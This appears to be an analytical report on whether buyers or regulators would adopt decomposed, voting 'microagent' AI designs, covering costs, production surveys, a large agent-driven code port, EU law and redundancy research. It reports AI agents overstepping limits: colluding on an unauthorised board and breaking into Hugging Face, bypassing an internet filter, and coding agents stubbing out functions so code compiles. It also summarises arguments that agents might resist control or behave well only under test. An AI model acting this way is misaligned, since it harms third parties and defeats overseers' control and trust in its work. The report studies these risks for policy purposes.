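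The design work also costs money. Suppose dividing the ledger task into steps costs $50,000 and each failure costs $1,000. If voting saves the buyer a net $39 per ledger, an accounting firm with 100 monthly clients needs about 13 months to recover the investment. If a new model cuts the single agent's failures to 1% before then, the buyer loses $1 per ledger by using voting.

### Benefits that go to other people

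Making a design safer can require a developer to spend more money or time, or to accept worse performance. Fewer errors may make up for some of this for the buyer. The rest benefits other people, so a buyer has little commercial reason to cover it.

Suppose a ledger failure costs the buyer $100 and costs suppliers and other outsiders $300. Voting then prevents $19.60 of expected losses for $10, so it is worthwhile overall. But the buyer receives only $4.90 of that benefit and will turn it down. Economists call the remaining $14.70 an external benefit, and markets tend to undersupply goods with largely external benefits.

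The gap is far wider for rare disasters. If strict limits on each model call cut the chance of a $1 billion accident from one in 100 million runs to one in a billion, the expected benefit would be $9 per run. A company that can lose at most $1 million before it goes bankrupt would bear a thousandth of the damage, so its share of the benefit would be less than a cent. Legal duties and liability could change that calculation. The probabilities here are invented, and nobody has measured whether decomposition reduces such accidents, which gives a buyer even less reason to pay for it.

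Some limits on agents benefit both the buyer and the public. An agent with read-only access can't delete its customer's records or damage other people's, so buyers will often want that limit for their own protection. But a buyer can also use voting without such limits, for instance by running three copies of a powerful model with full access to the company's accounts. Buyers who want reliability therefore won't necessarily want the features that are supposed to make decomposition safer.

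### Two predictions about what buyers would want

Writers on AI were arguing well before MAKER about whether safer designs could survive competition. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern predicts that autonomous agents will outcompete tool AIs, which only provide information and leave every action to a person.

Gwern argues that people become the bottleneck. If a person's approval takes half the time of each decision, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the speed. As AI improves, buyers gain more by removing the person, and eventually the person may make results worse. In chess played by teams of people and computers, the people at first improved the computers' play, but later lost games by overruling good moves or clicking on the wrong square. Customers also want results rather than advice.

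The essay adds that agents will be more capable than tools because they can choose which data to examine, how long to compute and what to try next. An agent can also imitate a tool by only answering, so it should never perform worse than one, provided it can learn when acting doesn't help.

Only part of this applies to microagents. MAKER made a million moves without human approval, so a decomposed system isn't necessarily a tool in Gwern's sense. The bottleneck argument even supports voting where votes can replace a human check. The capability argument is more damaging, because a microagent can't open a document that its designer left out of the prompt. An agent trained end to end can open it, and can also call for a vote when a step is worth checking.

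The best reply is that this argument compares what an agent could learn to do with what a tool actually does. A buyer has to choose among the agents on sale, and an agent that can take more actions can also do more damage. Gwern accepts that regulation, fear of rare disasters and worries about many systems failing together could slow or stop adoption, but adds that "the pressure will always be there".

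In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) predicts the opposite. He describes comprehensive AI services, a collection of systems that each do a bounded task and together can do anything a general agent could. One of these services develops new ones to meet new demands. Drexler argues that buyers value AI for particular results, such as a proof or a spacecraft design, and that no single result requires every ability, so building one self-improving general agent would offer "no compelling value".

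Drexler also thinks that separate components have practical advantages. Developers can test each one, reuse it elsewhere, and use competing systems to look for its mistakes. They can also control what it knows, since a component can't pass on information it never received. He expects reinforcement learning to produce good components rather than one system that does everything. He finds it implausible that training a single system is the best way to get both witty conversation and skilful driving, given how hard it was to transfer skills even between similar games.

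That last expectation now looks wrong. Companies sell general models that write software, reconcile ledgers and solve competition maths problems, and developers can turn one into a product mostly by writing prompts. One reason is that a developer can spread the cost of training over every copy in use, an advantage Drexler himself describes. The developer of a general model can spread that cost over all its customers, whereas someone who designs a chain of microagents for bank reconciliation can recover the design cost only from people with ledgers to reconcile.

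His wider argument is less affected by this, because it doesn't depend on the components being small or narrowly trained. His services can include agents with limited tasks. He also expects people will probably build general agents anyway unless someone actively prevents it, since so many want to. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a book on AI risk, similarly says that today's laboratories are building agents because it makes business sense and users want them.

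### How companies build the agents they use

Deployments are a better test of these predictions. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed developers of 86 systems that were in use or in pilot trials. The data come from April to November 2025, and many survey questions had answers for fewer than 86 systems.

Most of the agents had little autonomy. In the survey, 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams used fixed workflows. For example, one agent that helps clinicians get insurance approval always looks up the coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. It decides only how to carry out each stage. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and that agent ran in a sandbox with automatic tests.

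Companies therefore do voluntarily give up some capability for control, which supports Drexler's view. They also restrict access. One team's agent diagnoses faults in live systems but can only write reports for engineers, and another's has the same permissions as the employee using it. Supporters of microagents want these kinds of limits, and the companies adopted them to keep their own systems working.

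However, the models inside these workflows were mostly the powerful general ones that Gwern argues for. Seventeen of the 20 teams used closed models, mainly the best available at the time, and 14 did no further training. They said running costs were negligible next to the cost of the experts whose time the agents saved. For such teams, neither the savings from switching to small models nor the cost of sampling each answer three times would matter much, so price alone probably doesn't explain why voting is uncommon.

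Delay doesn't seem to explain it either, since 66% of the systems could take minutes or longer to respond. A more likely reason is that these teams already rely on people to catch mistakes. In the survey, 74% used human checks to evaluate their agents and 52% used another model as a judge. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no set of test cases with known answers, so they would have struggled to show that voting had reduced failures from 5% to 0.1%. Many of the tasks also required expert judgment, and repeated samples are most likely to make the same error on such tasks.

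Developers' reasons for building agents are consistent with the gap between private and public benefits. Among those surveyed, 80% wanted higher productivity and 12% wanted to reduce risk. Thirty-eight per cent ranked technical performance, which includes reliability, as their main challenge, while 3% chose governance. Pan and colleagues suggest that productivity is popular partly because it is easy to measure, whereas a reduction in risk takes a long time to observe. A product that mainly prevents rare accidents would be hard to sell to these companies even if it worked.

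The study's sample leans towards the researchers' own professional networks and towards companies in the Americas. It is also nearly a year old, and some teams may have removed checks since then because models can run for longer. Still, Pan and colleagues think human oversight could last as a deliberate design choice, because agents that assist experts are useful in themselves.

The popularity of fixed workflows isn't evidence that companies use massive decomposition. A ten-step workflow with a person at the end is very different from a million-step chain with a vote at every step. None of the study's 13 findings concerns voting among repeated answers, and Meyerson and colleagues' published results for MAKER come from a puzzle and from multiplication. Some companies may use massive decomposition privately, since they seldom publish how their agents work.

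### Paying for several attempts at once

Subscribers can buy parallel sampling in a simpler form. In July 2025, xAI launched Grok 4 Heavy, which has several agents work on the same question and compare their answers. It was part of a $300-a-month plan, while xAI's standard plan cost $30. In August, Google released Deep Think, which explores several lines of reasoning at once, in a plan that cost about $250 a month at launch.

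Someone who asks 100 hard questions a month would pay an extra $2.70 per question for the $300 plan. If the extra agents prevented five wrong answers in every 100, the upgrade would pay for itself under the buyer's rule when a wrong answer costs more than $54. A wrong answer could plausibly cost a lawyer or an engineer that much. However, these plans also include other features and higher usage limits, so their prices don't show what buyers pay for the sampling alone.

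These products sample answers to whole questions, so the customer doesn't have to divide up the task and each attempt can use everything in the prompt. They are evidence that companies see a market for extra reliability or capability, but the products don't use the narrow instructions and small models that the safety case for microagents depends on.

### Sixty-four agents and one engineer

Large coding projects come closer to massive decomposition, because they divide the work among many agents and have other agents check it. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), by Bun's creator, describes moving this widely used program for running JavaScript from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. Bun consisted of 535,496 lines of Zig, which leaves programmers to manage memory themselves. The team kept having to fix crashes and memory leaks, many of them caused by code that Rust's compiler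 would have rejected.

Sumner and Claude spent about three hours working out how to translate common patterns, and Claude recorded the results in a guide for the other agents. Another group of agents worked out how long each piece of data should stay in memory and put the answers in a shared table. Sumner then tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448.

The agents worked in groups of four. One wrote the new code, two reviewed it, and the fourth made the corrections. At the peak, 16 groups, or 64 agents, ran at once. Once all the files had a first translation, the groups moved on to about 16,000 compiler errors, then to commands that crashed, and finally to failing tests.

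The reviewers saw only the code changes, not the first agent's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. In one case, they found code that compiled but would have freed the same memory twice. The narrow context is useful here because a reviewer who hasn't seen the justification for a mistake may be less likely to accept it. But this process differs from voting, because the reviewers criticised one answer instead of producing their own.

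Dividing the work also created problems. Two minutes into the first full run, agents that shared a copy of the code began interfering with each other's changes, and Sumner had to ban the commands responsible. Later, agents told to make the code compile replaced some faulty functions with empty stand-ins, so he told reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it. He spent most of the 11 days reading the agents' output and having Claude change their instructions, though he didn't approve each step.

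Bun's existing test suite was probably the most important check. It makes more than a million checks and doesn't depend on the language Bun is written in. Sumner merged the new version only after it passed the suite on all six platforms, with no tests skipped or deleted. Voting would have added little to tests this thorough.

Sumner lists 19 known regressions, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. For example, one line checked a condition and also updated a list. Zig always ran it, but Rust removed the whole line from the released version, so the list never changed. Two reviewers had checked every line and missed this bug. All the agents ran on Claude, so this may be an example of shared errors.

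At public prices, the port cost about $165,000, or 31 cents per line of the original program. The agents processed about 113 input tokens for every token they generated, and 92% of that input came from the cache. Agents with long contexts show this pattern, and microagents would have a much lower ratio of input to output.

Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the program well would have needed about a year, working on nothing else. He says the team would never have done this. The real alternative was to keep fixing the bugs one at a time. A buyer in that position has to decide whether the new version is worth $165,000, not whether agents are cheaper than engineers.

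Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and employs Sumner, who used an early version of the company's Claude Fable 5 model. The account is therefore a company's description of its own product, and the public price isn't what the project cost Anthropic. The account also doesn't compare these agents with a single agent, or with groups that had no reviewers. The port shows that one engineer can direct many agents through a very large task, but not how much of the result came from splitting the work, from the reviews, from the tests or from the model.

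The task was also unusually easy to divide, because the old program already specified what every piece of the new one should do, much as MAKER's prompt supplied the strategy. The agents handled whole files and groups of errors, with a strong model deciding how to do each job. This is good evidence that buyers with a suitable task may want to divide it among agents, but weak evidence that they would divide it into single decisions.

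In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, an article in his newsletter for software engineers, Gergely thinks other teams could repeat the process. They would need a motivated engineer who knows the program very well, an extremely thorough test suite, and to be willing to spend heavily on tokens without knowing how well it will work. To save money, he suggests using the most expensive model for planning and cheaper ones for writing and reviewing code. Nearly all the cost of Zettl and Gosmar's pipeline came from the coder, so a cheaper model there would cut the largest expense, provided it can write the code. Most companies lack a test suite like Bun's, so they would still need people, votes or both to find the mistakes.

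## Whether regulation could require them

A law could change the buyer's choice in three ways. It could prescribe an architecture, for example by requiring any agent that handles payments to work in small steps and vote on each one. It could set a standard for reliability or human oversight and let developers decide how to meet it. Or it could make whoever sells or uses an agent pay for the harm the agent does to others.

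In the ledger example, a failure costs the buyer $100 and outsiders $300. Voting adds $10 per ledger and leaves a failure rate of 0.1%, but the buyer turns it down because most of the benefit goes to outsiders. The table shows what the buyer would do under each rule as the single agent improves.

| | Single agent fails 5% of the time | 1% | 0.4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total loss that voting prevents, per ledger | $19.60 | $3.60 | $1.20 |
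| No rule | no voting | no voting | no voting |
| Voting required by law | voting | voting | voting |
| At most 0.5% of ledgers may fail | voting | voting | no voting |
| Full liability for outsiders' losses | voting | no voting | no voting |

Voting is worth $10 only in the first column, so full liability gives the right result in all three columns, and no inspector has to know how the agent works. But outsiders have to notice the harm, trace it and win compensation. In the first column, the buyer chooses voting only if outsiders recover more than about 35% of their losses. Liability also does little to deter a company from risking a disaster that would bankrupt it, unless the law requires insurance.

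A standard that limits the failure rate to 0.5% applies before any harm occurs, and a buyer could meet it with human review instead of votes. But someone has to measure the failure rate, and showing with 95% confidence that it is within the limit takes about 600 ledgers without a failure. Compliance with a rule that requires voting is easier to check, but the rule forces buyers to keep paying $10 for voting after better agents have reduced its benefit to $1.20.

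### What European law asks for

The EU's AI Act comes closest to regulating these designs. The European Commission's official text of *Article 14* requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, notice when it goes wrong, override it and stop it safely. Oversight must be proportionate to the system's risk and autonomy. Microagents could make some of this easier, since the harness can alert a person whenever votes differ. But a harness can also stop a single agent between tool calls.

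One clause requires something like a vote by people. When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as their face, two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. The clause has exceptions for policing and border control.

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently. Their instructions must declare how accurate they are, but the article sets no figures. Robustness "may be achieved through technical redundancy solutions", which can include backup or fail-safe plans. The word "may" makes redundancy optional, so a single agent can comply.

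Both articles cover only high-risk systems, which are certain safety-related products and a fixed list of uses in areas such as hiring, credit and policing. Using an agent to score people's creditworthiness is on that list, but using one only to reconcile a company's ledger generally isn't.

The duties also start later than planned. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the amending law, the Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026. The text from the Council of the European Union (2026) moves the start to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Most systems already on the market by then come under the Act only if their design later changes significantly. This could discourage decomposition, because a company that rebuilt an existing hiring agent as microagents in 2028 might bring it under the Act.

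Splitting a system doesn't exempt it, either. The European Commission's *Article 6* exempts systems meant for "a narrow procedural task", but under the Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI systems* (2026), a developer could not claim this exemption for each of 40 microagents that together assess a loan application. The guidelines treat such a combination as one system, including when agents coordinate through linked actions. *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026), by the law firm Freshfields, explains that only a genuinely separable component can stay exempt. Sorting documents into fixed categories could qualify, but ranking them by usefulness would not. The guidelines are not binding, but they suggest that European regulators will neither reward nor penalise decomposition as such.

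No law or official standard in the EU, the United States, the United Kingdom or China appears to require or favour decomposed agents. This is clearest for the EU and less certain for the other three, where the relevant rules are spread over many sectors and agencies. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, concerns developers' safety plans and incident reports. The accord that six American technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is voluntary. It covers internal controls and outside auditors, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). An auditor might check whether agents stay within their permissions, but that check would apply to agents of any design.

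### When severity calls for a second channel

Safety engineers have long matched the amount of protection to the harm a failure could do. European rules for large aircraft require that a catastrophic failure be extremely improbable, which usually means about one per billion flight hours, and that no single fault can cause one. One flight computer can't meet the second condition, so manufacturers install several, though the rules don't specify how many.

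DO-178C, the guideline that authorities use to assess aircraft software, has five levels, from A for software whose failure could cause a crash to E for software whose failure has no effect on safety. Higher levels require more evidence from development and testing, and more checks by someone other than the author. A manufacturer may choose to use separately written versions of a program, but has to justify that choice.

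The industrial standard IEC 61508 ties redundancy to risk more directly. It has four safety integrity levels, with level 4 the strictest. If 60% to 90% of a complex component's failures are either harmless or caught by its own tests, one of the standard's routes limits a single channel of such components to level 1, two channels to level 2 and three to level 3.

A similar rule for agents might let an agent draft a reconciliation but require an independent check before it sends a large payment. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes adjusting the Act's controls to the severity and uncertainty of each risk, drawing on safety law's principle that precautions should be "reasonably practicable". Microagents that vote could provide the payment check, as could a human reviewer or a limit enforced by ordinary code.

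Redundancy can also stop a system when its programs disagree, instead of choosing an answer. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, describe two systems that each ran two separately written programs. On the Airbus A310, the control system for the slats and flaps disconnected if its programs disagreed for too long, and the crew could land without it. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, disagreement turned the signals red. A ledger system could likewise pass a line to the bookkeeper whenever its first three votes disagree. At MAKER's rate of disagreement, that would be about two lines in 300. But the system would not pass on a line where all three votes gave the same wrong answer.

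### Twenty-seven programs that failed together

Redundant hardware works well because parts usually wear out at different times. But a design fault is in the software from the start, and *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* notes that redundancy helps only to the extent that such faults cause independent failures.

Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in an experiment published in 1986. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification. The program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work and accepted each version only after it passed 200 test cases. They then ran all 27 on a million randomly generated cases and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference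 program.

Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of cases. But several programs often failed on the same input, and in some cases eight did. Knight and Leveson rejected, at the 99% confidence level, the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. In a questionnaire, the students largely agreed on which parts of the problem were hardest, which may explain the shared failures.

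Supporters of the method objected that the students were inexperienced and their programs poorly tested. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* compared the experiment's results with those of other experiments. The last column below shows how often a majority of three equally reliable versions would fail if their errors were independent.

| Experiment | Versions | One version fails | Three voting versions fail | If independent |
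|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson | 27 | 0.07% | 0.004% | 0.00015% |
| NASA and four universities | 20 | 0.6% | 0.02% | 0.011% |
| Kelly | 18 | 27% | 20% | 18% |

In the first experiment, voting cut failures by a factor of about 17, but the voted system still failed about 27 times as often as it would have if the versions had failed independently. The NASA team also rejected the hypothesis of independent failures, though its figures were much closer to what that hypothesis predicts. Kelly's versions failed so often that voting could hardly help, although his test cases may have been chosen to be difficult.

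Some programs also failed together because of different mistakes in apparently unrelated parts of the code. Knight and Leveson cite a study of eight versions in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused joint failures, perhaps because test designers overlook the same cases as programmers.

A rule that only requires three votes therefore guarantees very little. Samples from one model given one prompt should be even less likely to fail independently than programs written by 27 people. A company could also comply by sampling at temperature 0, where the three answers would nearly always be the same. There would be near-perfect agreement in its log, but the votes would have prevented almost no errors.

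The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun using language models to write many versions of the same program, which used to be too expensive for most purposes. A rule could require the versions to come from different models or separately written prompts. It would also have to require evidence of how often the versions fail together, since versions made in different ways can still contain the same errors.

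For the rarest failures, such evidence may be impossible to get. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli argue that testing can't establish the reliability of life-critical software, whether or not it uses redundant versions. Confirming a rate of one failure in a billion hours with 95% confidence would take about three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. Experiments also can't confirm that redundant versions fail independently at that level.

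### A mandate, and the trouble with defining a step

The main argument for a mandate is that careful developers now lose sales to careless ones. If every company had to add voting, none would be at a disadvantage for doing so.

Regulation would bind every seller, which is a good argument for it, but not for an architecture rule in particular, because a standard or a liability rule would bind them too. An architecture rule has an advantage only where nobody can measure the outcome in time, as with rare disasters. Aviation, for example, has a rule against single faults that cause catastrophes, and engineers can check a design for such faults without waiting for crashes. A similar rule for agents would set a structural limit, such as a ban on any one agent both preparing and approving a large payment. Inspectors could check that without deciding how small a step should be.

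A law requiring microagents would have to define a step, which is hard. If a step is one model call, GPT-5 could execute more than 2,000 moves in a single turn and still comply. If a step is one action, an orchestrator could comply with the single action "give the whole ledger to this agent". A token limit would be easier to enforce, but some legitimate decisions require reading long documents.

Developers could also relabel what they already sell. A company could split its agent's run into 300 calls and pass the full history to each one. It would then have 300 "microagents" that together have all the information and abilities of the original agent. The EU's approach of assessing a combined system as a whole would help, but regulators would have to examine the information and permissions each call has, not just count the calls.

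A mandate would also apply only where a government can enforce it. The EU can impose conditions on agents sold or used there, so foreign companies would have to comply to reach its customers. Those companies could still sell ordinary agents elsewhere and might take business from European exporters. This objection is weaker if the rule covers a larger market.

The rule might also become outdated. MAKER dates from November 2025, and a law based on it could still require votes on every step even after single agents rarely make mistakes. Legislators could add an expiry date or let developers use any design that passes the same tests. The second option would make the mandate a reliability standard, with microagents as one approved way to comply, and is probably the most defensible version of the idea.

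### Proposals to limit autonomous agents

Some researchers would restrict end-to-end trained agents directly. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (2024), Cohen, Kolt and colleagues argue that a sufficiently capable agent trained by reinforcement learning to plan over long periods would have reason to secure its reward by resisting human control. They also argue that safety tests of such an agent would be either dangerous or uninformative, because it could behave well during the tests. They conclude that governments should not allow developers to build such agents.

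Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, proposes a broader scheme in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He would apply the strictest liability to systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and treat systems that lack one of these more lightly. This would give companies a financial reason to build narrower tools but would not require any particular architecture.

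One objection, from Gwern, is that customers will keep wanting agents that act for them, so any such limit would be under constant pressure. Another is that companies already sell agents trained over long runs, so a ban would need a threshold for "sufficiently capable". METR has had difficulty measuring the newest models, which suggests that this threshold would be hard to set.

The two proposals would also treat a massively decomposed agent differently. Its models need no training on long tasks, so a ban based on such training might not cover it, even if the whole system ran for weeks. Under Aguirre's scheme, many narrow microagents could together still count as general and autonomous. The ban makes sense if the danger comes mainly from what training rewards, and Aguirre's scheme makes sense if it comes mainly from what the finished system can do. Supporters of microagents usually rely on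 both ideas, since they want small models as well as narrow permissions.

### What developers did after the incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a hacking evaluation broke into the AI company Hugging Face. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them had joined the attack. Meyerson and colleagues expect separate agents to find it harder to collude, but this case suggests that running agents separately does little to prevent collusion unless the harness blocks communication. A microagent that can only return the number of a ledger entry would have far fewer ways to contact another than these agents, which had tools and long tasks.

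OpenAI responded by pausing part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and holding back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (2026). It then released GPT-6 Astra but limited the model's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers. On 20 September, another agent got past a filter on its internet access during training. OpenAI paused all other work in which its most capable models use tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

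Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations, and the company halted its external hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Both companies later promised to let outside evaluators work inside them.

Some of these measures narrowed what agents could do. Taking away tools is a severe limit, and restricting hacking abilities to a few testers is a lasting one. But the companies presented the pauses as temporary and mostly added containment, monitoring and outside scrutiny around the same general agents. Neither announced that it would divide its agents' work among microagents. Microagents might not have suited the work anyway, since several of the incidents occurred in evaluations meant to find out what a capable agent can do when free to act.

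A law that required every agent on sale to consist of microagents would not have covered either incident. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in a developer's own evaluation, and the one that got past the filter in September was still in training.
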